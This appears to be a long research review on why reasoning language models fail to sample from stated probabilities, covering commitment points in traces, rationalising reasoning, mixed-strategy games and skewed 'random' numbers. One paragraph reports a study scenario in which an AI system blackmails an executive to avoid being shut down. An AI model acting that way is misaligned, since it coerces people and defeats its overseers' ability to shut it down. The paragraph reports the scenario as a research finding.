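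Tests that truncate a single model's reasoning can place the turning point earlier. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. They excluded traces for problems that the model could solve without one. One sentence usually raised the model's confidence much more than any other. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of 500 competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the turning point varied mainly with the model. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 per cent.

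The text after that sentence mattered much less, although it was full of hedging and rechecking. When the researchers altered 20 per cent of the numbers in the part up to the turning point and removed the rest, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61 per cent of cases. When they made the same change to the part after the turning point, it kept its answer in 95 per cent.

These forced answers show when the model was able to give its final answer. On a problem with one solution, that may be when it finishes a calculation it would have made in almost any trace. Different traces from GPT-OSS-20B did tend to pass through the same wrong guesses before reaching the answer. A choice between A and B needs no calculation once the odds are known, so the model could commit much earlier or later than on these problems.

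### The objection that the trace only rationalises

If a model picks its answer before it reasons, the trace only justifies a choice already made, and no sentence in it decides the answer. Several experiments give this view some support.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. They built probes, simple classifiers that predict a model's eventual answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most scores were above 0.9. The exception was a logical deduction task, where reasoning helped the models most and scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

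The direction that the probe identified also influenced the answer. Adding it to the activations throughout the reasoning often reversed the model's answer, and the reasoning sometimes included made-up facts to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

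The probe compares different questions, so its results can't explain why fresh calls with the same prompt give different answers. The activations before the first token are the same in all of those calls, so the probe gives the same reading whether a call ends in yes or no. If the model had said yes with probability 0.3 on every question, no probe could have beaten guessing except by luck. Scores near 1, such as those on the anachronism task, are possible only if the model gives the same answer in nearly every call on the great majority of questions.

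A firm early choice therefore leaves no randomness to find in the reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Across five versions of the system prompt, it recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed. It recommended driving in ten runs and neither in six. Letting it reason first made little difference. If a model leans equally firmly towards B on the 0.3 prompt, it will almost never answer A, whatever it writes about probability. Foster's results for Gemma 4 at low stated probabilities fit this description, though they do not show when the model committed.

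Nine of Jo's ten correct answers ("drive") came from runs in which the model reasoned first. For six of the ten, Jo asked a second model, trained to interpret activations, which way the first was leaning just before it stated its choice. In five of the six, the reading was "walk". The sample is tiny, but this suggests that the model leaned towards walking even in runs where it chose to drive, and that something in the text overrode that leaning late.

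When a model leans only weakly toward an answer, the reasoning text determines its choice. This was the case for the résumé prompts, which averaged 46.3 per cent yes. It was also the case for the deception scenarios, since Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations that had produced both outcomes. The text can override even a stronger leaning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfect.

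Activations during the trace also carry information about the odds. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the whole distribution of answers that resampling from a given token would produce. Probes on the activations of the small Llama model that wrote the trace had an error of 0.11, against 0.19 for probes on a different model that read the same text. So the first model's activations contained information about its likely answers that the other model could not extract from the text. The test covered only ten questions. On a question about profit and loss, steering the model towards another answer worked fairly well until it wrote the word "loss" and hardly at all afterwards.

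A narrower form of the objection survives. A token sampled early in the trace may settle the choice, and everything after it may be justification, as with Mia Sara. In that case the choice depends on the text but not on the reasons given in it. Macar and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which an AI system learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail an executive to prevent it. Some traces contained sentences about the system's own survival. The researchers regenerated the text until no such sentence appeared, which took only a few attempts, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as sending an email threatening to expose the executive's affair, had more effect.

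A sentence can also predict the outcome without having much influence on it. In the résumé study, 99 per cent of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but the sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

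## Arguments that turn a mixture into one option

A reasoning model that has to choose between options with fixed probabilities often works out the probabilities correctly and then argues for a single option. If nearly every trace ends with an argument for the same option, each option's frequency across samples ends up near 0 or 1, whatever its intended probability. Most of these arguments are sound in some setting, so the error is easy to miss in a single trace.

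### The step at one half

Yang and Zhang (November 2025) asked eight models to return a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. As p passed one half, all eight models went from almost never returning a 1 to almost always returning one. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a 1 in two of 100 calls. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made almost no difference.

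The step overrode strong preferences for particular words. At even odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98 per cent of the time. When the stated probability of "sun" was 49 per cent and the prompt listed it first, the model never chose it. The pattern was less regular with three options. When 0, 1 and 2 had probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, five models ranged from never choosing 0 to always choosing it.

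Foster tested newer models a year later and compared answers with and without reasoning. The prompt named a letter and gave it a probability of 1, 10, 25, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 75, 90 or 99 per cent. Three open-weight models gave 480 replies per probability in each mode. Three commercial models, which Foster ran only with reasoning, gave 120. The error is the distance in percentage points between the stated probability and the observed share of replies, averaged over the nine probabilities.

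| Model | Error, immediate answers | Error, with reasoning | Less likely letter chosen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 0 of 3,840 |
| Gemma 4 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 0 of 3,840 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 29.8 | 18.7 | 46 of 3,840 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 16.8 | 0 of 960 |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 18.6 | 6 of 960 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 15.5 | 0 of 960 |

The last column covers the eight unequal probabilities. A model that followed the instruction would have chosen the less likely letter about 666 times in 3,840, or 166 times in 960.

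The models' errors when they reason are about what we would expect from a model that always chose the likelier letter and split evenly when the odds were even. Such a model would miss by 1, 10, 25 and 33.3 percentage points on each side of one half and by nothing at one half, for an average of 15.4 points. All six models are at or slightly above that average, and most of the excess comes from the even-odds prompt. Qwen3.8, for example, chose the named letter 76.7 per cent of the time on that prompt, a miss of 26.7 points that adds 3 points to its average.

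Reasoning brought the three open-weight models to this step from different starting points. Qwen3.8's immediate answers were roughly sensitive to the odds, and reasoning doubled its error. Nemotron's immediate answers favoured whichever letter the prompt named, choosing it 56 per cent of the time even when its stated probability was 1/100. Their error was 29.8 points, slightly worse than a fair coin's 29.0, and reasoning reduced that error. Gemma 4 took the likelier letter in every immediate answer at unequal odds, so arguments in the trace cannot have caused its step. When Foster gave the models a tool returning a random number between 0 and 1, the errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, close to what sampling noise alone would produce.

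### The argument from choosing only once

One argument for turning a mixture into one option starts from the fact that the model will give a single answer. That answer cannot be 30 per cent A and 70 per cent B, so it has to be A or B. B is more likely, so the model should answer B.

Choosing the likeliest option every time is the right way to reason about a hidden fact when the score depends on being correct. Suppose a player has to guess the colour of a marble drawn from a bag that is 30 per cent white and 70 per cent black. Always guessing black is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing white 30 per cent of the time and black the rest is right in only 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 per cent of cases. People often get this wrong. Rubinstein (2002) found that economics students spread their choices over several options in a task where the best plan was to pick the likeliest one all five times.

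In the prompt "Choose A with probability 0.3, otherwise B", the 0.7 probability of B describes how the model is supposed to choose. It is not evidence that B is correct, because there is no hidden letter to guess. A single answer can be B with a probability of 70 per cent, just as a coin tossed once has a probability of landing heads, although it cannot be B with a frequency of 70 per cent. The argument that the model should answer B because B is likelier assumes that the model will make a draw. Once the model concludes that it should answer B, the probability of B is 1, and the 0.7 no longer describes the choice. The argument is a correct answer to a different question, which is what letter a fair draw would most probably produce.

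The gene-sequencing problem is harder because each ambiguous fragment did come from either gene A or gene B, and B is the better guess. Suppose 1,000 such fragments arrive and 400 of them came from A. Assigning them all to B gets 600 right, while assigning 40 per cent to A at random gets about 520 right. But the task is to get the totals right. If A already has 1,000 fragments and B has 1,500, assigning all the new ones to B lowers A's share from 40 to about 29 per cent, whereas random assignment keeps it at about 40. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested on this problem calculated that they should answer A 40 per cent of the time, but almost never did.

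A model might also settle on B because it reasons that it cannot make a random draw. Foster searched the reasoning for phrases such as "cannot randomize" and found them in 88 per cent of Nemotron's replies to the stated-probability prompts, 68 per cent of Qwen3.8's and 45 per cent of Haiku's. Other replies described an imagined coin flip or die roll. The claim that a model cannot randomize is only partly true, since the sampler draws each token at random, but the model has to give those draws the right odds. A phrase search shows that a trace contains the phrase, not that the phrase influenced the answer.

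The premise that there is only one choice is doubtful when many calls receive the same prompt. This situation resembles the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about an agent who cannot tell which of several identical decisions it is making. Foster tested a case where the premise is plainly false, in which each model made ten decisions in a row at the same odds and could see its earlier choices.

The record made some models' frequencies more accurate without making their choices random. At even odds, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 per cent of the time, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, so each choice was predictable from the one before. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. At a stated probability of 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with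 about 12 expected from independent draws. It was filling a quota, and it almost never chose the less likely letter on the first decision. Even with the record, the commercial models nearly always chose the same letter at unequal odds. Haiku chose the less likely letter five times in 960.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections within a single reply. When they asked for two digits with p = 0.49, the first was nearly always 0 and the second nearly always 1.

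Alternation can make a model appear to mix. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play 50 rounds of matching pennies, with the 50–50 equilibrium stated in the prompt. They measured how far the players' frequencies were from equilibrium, on a scale that reaches 1 in this game when each player always makes the same choice. The three larger models scored 0.06 or less when they answered directly, but they did so by alternating. In some runs at temperature zero, both players chose each option exactly half the time, yet one player won every round. When the three larger models reasoned step by step, their distances rose to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.59. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, was far from equilibrium either way.

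### Computing the mix and then choosing one side

In a game, the model has to find the odds itself, which gives it another way to end up choosing a single option. Foster used a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. These are the dollar prizes when the base prize is 100 and Row's prize for matching on Top and Left is multiplied by 8.

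| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row 800, Column 100 | Row 100, Column 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 100, Column 200 | Row 200, Column 100 |

Raising Row's prize changes only Column's equilibrium mix, as in Silva's game with the seven-coin prize. Row still plays Top half the time. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row 800q + 100(1 − q) and Bottom earns 100q + 200(1 − q), which are equal at q = 1/8. With a multiplier of 4, q rises to 1/4.

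The table gives the models' choices with reasoning. The last column shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an informed opponent could earn, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

| Model | Top as Row, multiplier 8 | Left as Column, multiplier 4 | Left as Column, multiplier 8 | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
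| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 24.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 56.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |

Foster read 68 randomly drawn replies from the games with multipliers of 4 and 8 to see how the models reached a choice. All 16 Gemma 4 replies, all 12 Qwen3.8 replies and all 20 Haiku replies as Column worked out an equilibrium mix and then gave reasons for a single action. Two of the Haiku replies got their own mix wrong, and one left it unfinished. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

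The sample is small, and Foster defined the categories after seeing the replies. The stated reasons may also not have produced the choices. They do show that these models could usually describe mixing, but failed when turning the mix into a choice.

### The argument from indifference

Once a model has found the equilibrium, it can reason that the other player is using the equilibrium mix, so both of its own options earn the same and it loses nothing by choosing either one. This reasoning is valid for a single choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that every option a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must be a best response by itself. The expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, so if one option earned less than another, the player would gain by shifting probability away from it.

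The argument assumes that Column plays the equilibrium mix. It fails as a policy because, if every call follows it and chooses Top, Column can learn this and stop using that mix. In the game with a multiplier of 8, a Column player who expects Top will play Right and earn 200 each time instead of 150 on average. Row then earns 100 instead of 187.50, and Bottom is now the better choice for Row.

Game theorists have long disputed why a player who is indifferent between options would mix them. Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" does not fit how theorists use the term. Osborne and Rubinstein object to the simplest reading of a mixed strategy, in which a player deliberately consults a random device. They point out that a child playing matching pennies is more likely to be guessing what the other child will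 do. A tax authority does randomize on purpose, but it wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and is not indifferent between rates.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that players don't need to randomize, an idea known as purification. Suppose that in Foster's game with a multiplier of 4, Column also gets a private bonus for playing Left, equally likely to be any amount from -$1 to $1, and Row has a similar private bonus for Top. If Row plays Top 50.25 per cent of the time, Left earns Column 50 cents less than Right before the bonus. Column therefore prefers Left whenever its bonus exceeds 50 cents, which happens a quarter of the time. Column always has a definite reason for its choice, but to someone who can't see the bonus, it appears to be mixing at almost exactly the equilibrium odds.

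Differences between reasoning traces could in principle act as the private bonus, since one trace might focus on a consideration that favours Left and another on one that favours Right. But Harsanyi's result depends on both players' frequencies adjusting until the thresholds fall in the right places, and nothing comparable adjusts a model's traces. As Column, Gemma 4 and Haiku do seem to mix, since their shares of Left are not far from equilibrium. But when the multiplier doubled and the equilibrium share of Left halved, Gemma 4's share fell only from 16.2 to 14.7 per cent and Haiku's from 19.4 to 16.7 per cent.

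Osborne and Rubinstein also object that purified behaviour is fragile. If a manager's choices depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often the manager makes each choice. Listing order influences models in a similar way. At a stated probability of one half, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the named letter 35 per cent of the time when it came first in the prompt and 67 per cent when it came second. Pooled across both orders, its share was 51 per cent, which would look like an accurate coin flip.

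On a third reading, found in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), each player always takes a definite action, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about which one. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* adopts the same view and treats a player's mixture as the other players' conjecture about that player's action. On this view, a model that argues its way to Top is not irrational, provided that its opponent is suitably uncertain about its choice. An opponent who can run the same model on the same prompt a few dozen times will not have that uncertainty.

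In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, each player assigns some probability to the opponent finding out the player's mix before moving. In ordinary matching pennies, suppose Player 1 plays heads with probability p and the opponent finds this out with probability t. An opponent who finds out takes advantage, and Player 1 loses |2p − 1| coins on average. Otherwise the opponent plays 50–50 and the average loss is zero. The overall average loss is t|2p − 1|. If t > 0, this is zero only at p = 1/2, so Player 1 is no longer indifferent, and mixing evenly is strictly better than every alternative.

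Foster measured how much an opponent could gain by predicting a model's choices. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to calculate what that action would earn. The opponent gained between 16 and 56 per cent over its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. The 56 per cent gain was against Nemotron, probably because Nemotron, as Column, chose the first-listed action in more than 95 per cent of replies. When that action was Left, a Row opponent with a multiplier of 8 could take 800 dollars nearly every time, compared with an equilibrium average of 187.50 dollars. This pattern can't be seen in the pooled share of Left, which was 46.9 per cent.

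### How models break the tie

Indifference alone does not select an option, so a model that accepts the argument needs some other reason to choose. If that reason is the same in every trace, the model will always choose the same option.

Several comparisons favour Top for Row. With a multiplier of 8, Top and Bottom have the same worst outcome, 100 dollars, but Top's best outcome is 800 and Bottom's is 200. If Column's two actions were equally likely, Top would earn 450 on average and Bottom 150. Some Qwen3.8 replies compared regrets, meaning how much better the other action would have been. The largest possible regret is 100 dollars for Top and 700 for Bottom. None of these comparisons accounts for the fact that Column can also see Row's prizes and will avoid Left. With no comparison favouring Bottom, the models chose Top in at least 95 per cent of replies.

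When the models played Column, their reasons conflicted. All ten Haiku replies that chose Right cited its larger equilibrium weight, repeating the one-choice argument that the more probable option is the one to play. The Left replies from Haiku and Gemma 4 broke the tie between the options by choosing the one with higher joint earnings. The Gemma 4 replies assumed that Row would respond optimally, which gives Column 100 dollars either way. If Column chooses Left, Row plays Top and the two players earn 900 dollars together, but if Column chooses Right, Row plays Bottom and they earn 300. Left is therefore more generous to Row, although the prompt didn't ask the model to care about the other player's earnings.

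Foster deliberately sampled equal numbers of Left and Right replies from Gemma 4 and Haiku as Column, so the sample cannot show how common each argument is. It does suggest that their apparent mixing arises because some traces settle on equilibrium weight and others on joint earnings, with odds that are not set by the 1/8 or 1/4 in the analysis.

When the multiplier is 2, the game is symmetrical and the prizes favour neither action. As Row, Qwen3.8 chose the first-listed action in 1,432 of 1,440 replies, Nemotron did so in 1,438, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. In a subset of those games with a base prize of 100 dollars, 98.5 per cent of Qwen3.8's traces described the choice as arbitrary. That description was wrong, because the model almost always chose whichever action was listed first.

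### Guessing the opponent's guesses

In some traces, the model drops the equilibrium and tries to predict the opponent's choice. Yang and Zhang observed this in a game with a business setting. A startup and a larger rival that wants to drive it out of the market choose at the same time between a luxury and an affordable product. The startup earns 10 million dollars if it alone chooses luxury, 15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. If the rival wants to minimize the startup's earnings, the startup should choose luxury 60 per cent of the time, which earns it 6 million on average whatever the rival does.

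In a sample reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the 15 million would tempt the startup towards the affordable product, that the rival would expect this and also choose affordable, and that the startup should therefore choose luxury. Each step responds sensibly to the one before, but the argument has no natural stopping point. A rival who reasoned one step further would choose luxury too and leave the startup with nothing. The answer therefore depends on where the reasoning stops. The frequencies that Yang and Zhang recorded in this game had no consistent relation to the correct mix.

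In Foster's game, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped reasoning at different points depending on its role. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it played Right. These beliefs contradict each other. If Gemini played against itself with a multiplier of 8, Row would usually earn 100 dollars by playing Top, when Bottom would have earned 200. In two of the ten Row replies that Foster read, the model went a step further, expected Column to anticipate Top, and chose Bottom.

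Predicting the opponent is sometimes justified, because a mixed strategy protects a player from exploitation but does not take advantage of a predictable opponent. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025), five models played one another at a card-like game with seven numbered horses each, in which picking an unused horse at random is an equilibrium strategy. Each round, the system gave each model a random pick to use or ignore, so the experiment tested the decision to randomize rather than the ability to produce randomness. The stronger models followed the random picks more closely when the prompt stated that uniform choice was the equilibrium, and dropped them against weaker opponents that they could beat with a fixed plan. The weaker models mostly ignored the random picks whatever the prompt. In one set of games, OpenAI's o4-mini first supposed that choosing at random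 was the equilibrium, then doubted this and looked for a cleverer strategy.

A source of randomness doesn't help a model that has already argued for one side. Foster's models could also draw a random number during the game, and how often they did so varied with the prizes. Gemma 4 requested a draw in 98 per cent of decisions when the multiplier was 2 but in only 7 per cent when it was 4 or 8. Gemini drew every time at 2 and in 38 per cent of decisions at 8. Haiku drew nearly every time, and its average distance from equilibrium fell from 17.3 to 2.2 percentage points. With the tool available, an informed opponent could still gain between 4 and 14 per cent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

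### Whether training on right answers explains the habit

Yang and Zhang suggest that the step at one half came from, or grew stronger through, reinforcement learning on difficult questions with checkable answers. This is plausible because such questions have a correct answer, so a model that is 70 per cent confident in one answer and 30 per cent in another should give the first. Also, if the reward scores each answer separately, mixing answers never scores higher on average than always giving the best one. But Yang and Zhang did not compare models trained in different ways, so their explanation is still a conjecture.

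*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base model of Llama 3.1, trained only to predict text, with four versions that had further training. Three came from Tulu, an open training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's Llama Instruct. The models played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and a hiding game, against an opponent that could read their probabilities and picked the best reply to their most likely move. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the versions with 70 billion parameters.

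| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing uniformly at random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, trained on preferences between answers | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe, including reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Further training clearly made the models easier to predict, but the results give less support to the idea that right-answer training is the cause. Tulu's reinforcement learning stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and the full recipe scored almost the same as the version trained on preferences. With 8 billion parameters, the full recipe did about five points worse in each game. The larger losses were already present in the versions without the reinforcement learning stage. However,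 Tulu uses little reinforcement learning by the standards of current reasoning models, and West and Potts measured the probabilities of immediate moves, so they did not test models that reason first.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like (2026)* compares how well base models and their later versions predict people's choices in experiments. Reasoning models did slightly worse on average than instruction-tuned ones, and both did worse than their base models. The paper questions whether more deterministic answers fully explain the decline. A model that had only become more certain would keep the same top choice, so it should predict people's most common choices at least as accurately as before.

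The models may also have picked up this habit from text written by people. This explanation is a strong candidate in the game. Foster took the design from a human experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96 per cent of people in Row's position chose Top at the highest prize, much like the models. With a multiplier of 4 and a base prize of 100 dollars, Gemini named one or both of these economists in its reasoning for 42 per cent of its Row replies. When the odds are stated, imitation would lead the models to spread their choices in rough proportion to the odds, as people tend to do even when they would do better to choose the likelier option every time. The models almost never spread their choices this way.

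## Imagined dice and other skewed draws

In some traces, the model uses an imagined random draw instead of arguing for either letter. Given the prompt "Choose A with probability 0.3, otherwise B", it imagines a ten-sided die, decides that 1, 2 and 3 mean A, writes that it rolled a 7, and answers B. This procedure would give the right frequency if the die were fair.

The roll is random in that the sampler draws the token "7" as it draws any other token. Whether the roll is fair depends on the probabilities that the network gives to the ten numbers at that point in the text. If each had a probability of one tenth, the imagined die would be as good as a real one at T = 1. Everything after the roll is arithmetic, so any skew in the roll carries over to the answer, and the probability of A is the total probability that the network gave to 1, 2 and 3.

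A more elaborate method can have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-14B was asked for a random letter. It chose the number 1234, squared it, took four digits from the middle of the result, divided them by 26 and converted the remainder, 13, to the letter m. This resembles an early kind of random number generator, but the starting number is the only free choice, and 1234 always leads to m. When models had to choose their own starting numbers, the numbers they chose were skewed too.

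### Favourite numbers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for uniform random values 200 times in each of five formats. For an integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. For 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97 per cent. For a coin flip, it gave heads in 85 per cent. Its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for uniform draws. When 42 was ruled out, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52 per cent of calls, and when 7 was ruled out, it gave 3 in 71 per cent.

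Jang and colleagues repeated the test on five other models from different developers to check that the result was not peculiar to GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The table shows the results for integers from 1 to 100.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of 200 calls | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
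| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A fair generator would give about 87 different numbers in 200 calls. GPT-5.4 came closest, but its most common number still appeared 11 times as often as expected. Newer versions of these models exist, and the table shows no steady improvement from one generation to the next.

The favourites differ between models, but the numbers that models avoid are more predictable. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found that, with reasoning switched off, instruction-tuned models almost never return either end of the range and choose multiples of ten at most 12 per cent as often as a fair draw would. Base models choose multiples of ten at about the fair rate. People have similar habits. In four surveys with 1,770 respondents in total, 28 per cent of those asked for a digit chose 7, and the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka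 suggested that people were trying to give an answer that looked spontaneous. Models may avoid endpoints and round numbers because these don't look random, although a fair draw produces them as often as any other number.

### From a favourite number to a choice

Suppose a model has to choose A with probability q. It imagines a number from 1 to 100 and answers A if the number is at most 100q, and B otherwise. If it writes 42 in 78 per cent of its traces, the frequency of A depends mainly on whether 42 is above 100q. At q = 0.40, 42 means B, so the model answers A at most 22 per cent of the time. At q = 0.45, 42 means A, so the model answers A at least 78 per cent of the time. Raising the intended probability by 5 percentage points therefore raises the frequency of A by at least 56 percentage points.

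The result also depends on how the model sets up the rule. It could just as well answer B if the number is at most 100(1 − q) and A otherwise. With a fair draw, the two rules give the same probabilities. If the model draws its favourite number, 42, they give opposite answers when q is near one half.

| Intended probability of A | Frequency of A if low numbers mean A | Frequency of A if low numbers mean B |
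|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | At most 22% | At most 22% |
| 0.40 | At most 22% | At most 22% |
| 0.45 | At least 78% | At most 22% |
| 0.55 | At least 78% | At most 22% |
| 0.60 | At least 78% | At least 78% |
| 0.70 | At least 78% | At least 78% |

A model that always wrote 47, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, would never choose A under the first rule when q is below 0.47 and would always choose it otherwise. Its answers alone would look very much like those of a model that argues for the likelier option every time.

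For the 0.3 prompt with a ten-sided die, a model that rolls 7 in 97 per cent of traces answers A at most 3 per cent of the time. To choose A one time in a hundred, a model might answer A only if it draws a 1. Models that avoid endpoints would then almost never choose A, while DeepSeek V3.2, whose most frequent draw was 1, would choose it about 33 per cent of the time.

### Numbers drawn inside the reasoning

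The favourites in the table come from replies that gave only a number. A number in the middle of a trace follows different text, so its distribution could differ. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, using five target distributions and ten ways of prompting.

They measured the error as the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed frequencies. For a choice between two options, this is the gap between the intended probability of A and its overall frequency. The table shows three of the targets and the average over all five.

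| Prompt | Even choice among 1 to 5 | Fair coin | Two options at 0.7 and 0.3 | Average over five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for one sample | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Algorithm with a stated random number | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| List of 20 samples in one reply | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Statement of the probabilities | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

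The step-by-step prompt told the model to silently identify the options and simulate a draw, then reply with only the result. This row therefore shows the effect of telling the model to think, without any written reasoning. About three quarters of the improvement came from the fair coin.

The algorithmic prompt tests an imagined draw by telling the model to write out the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contains u. For the target of 0.7 and 0.3, any u up to 0.7 means the first option. In 200 replies, the stated u ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The model therefore gave the first option every time, whereas a uniform u would have exceeded 0.7 in about 60 replies. If u had the same distribution in the 0.3 prompt, with A assigned the range up to 0.3, the model would rarely choose A, because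 0.3 is nearly three standard deviations below the mean.

The model's answer did not always follow from the number u it had written. On three of the targets, the answer matched u in 97.5 to 100 per cent of replies, so a skewed u explains the failures there. But on two targets with five options each, the answer matched u in only 37.5 and 20 per cent of replies.

Gu and colleagues noticed similar mismatches in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, its imagined generator produced a 3 and the model answered 8. Google supplies only a summary of the reasoning, so the summary may have introduced this mismatch. In another example, the imagined generator produced a 7 and then a 1, and the model went back to the 7. A model that chooses which draws to keep can skew the result even if each draw is fair.

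Larger models have trouble producing random numbers, but they can correctly do the arithmetic that turns one into a sample. When Gu and colleagues put a true random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters converted it into digits and normally distributed values that passed the statistical tests.

A model can describe a distribution with low error without drawing from it. When the model stated probabilities, ordinary software made the draws. When GPT-4o wrote lists, it put the items in nearly the same order each time, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between the orderings from different calls. The proportions within a list were right because the model arranged the items to match the distribution. Anyone who used only the first item of each list would get nearly the same item every time, and when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one, the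 errors returned to between 0.30 and 0.60.

### Where the skew comes from

Training after the initial text-prediction stage accounts for much of the skew. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage. Its average distance from five stated distributions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The last stage added the least, which agrees with West and Potts's results for Tulu models in games.

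In a second test, Jang and colleagues took the difference between the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version and applied varying amounts of it. For Qwen2.5, the error rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125 per cent. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code, but no instruction training, had a slightly lower error than its base model. The increase in error seems to come from learning to respond to instructions rather than from additional training in general.

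A trained model's favourite can depend on small internal details. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied number choices in three Qwen3 models. They asked the 4-billion-parameter version for a number between 1 and 40 in 16 different wordings, and it gave 17 in about 2 per cent of replies. When they set the activation of one selected neuron to zero, the share rose to 77 per cent. The sampler was the same in both cases, so the change came from the probabilities that the network supplied. Huang and Liu did not establish how training creates such preferences. Their result suggests why the text before an imagined draw could matter, because different reasoning produces different activations, which could change the favourite.

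### Uniform and Gaussian targets

Gu and colleagues tested models on three standard distributions: the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian, a bell curve where values near the mean are most common. Two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models each produced 1,024 samples in separate calls. Most of them wrote long reasoning traces first.

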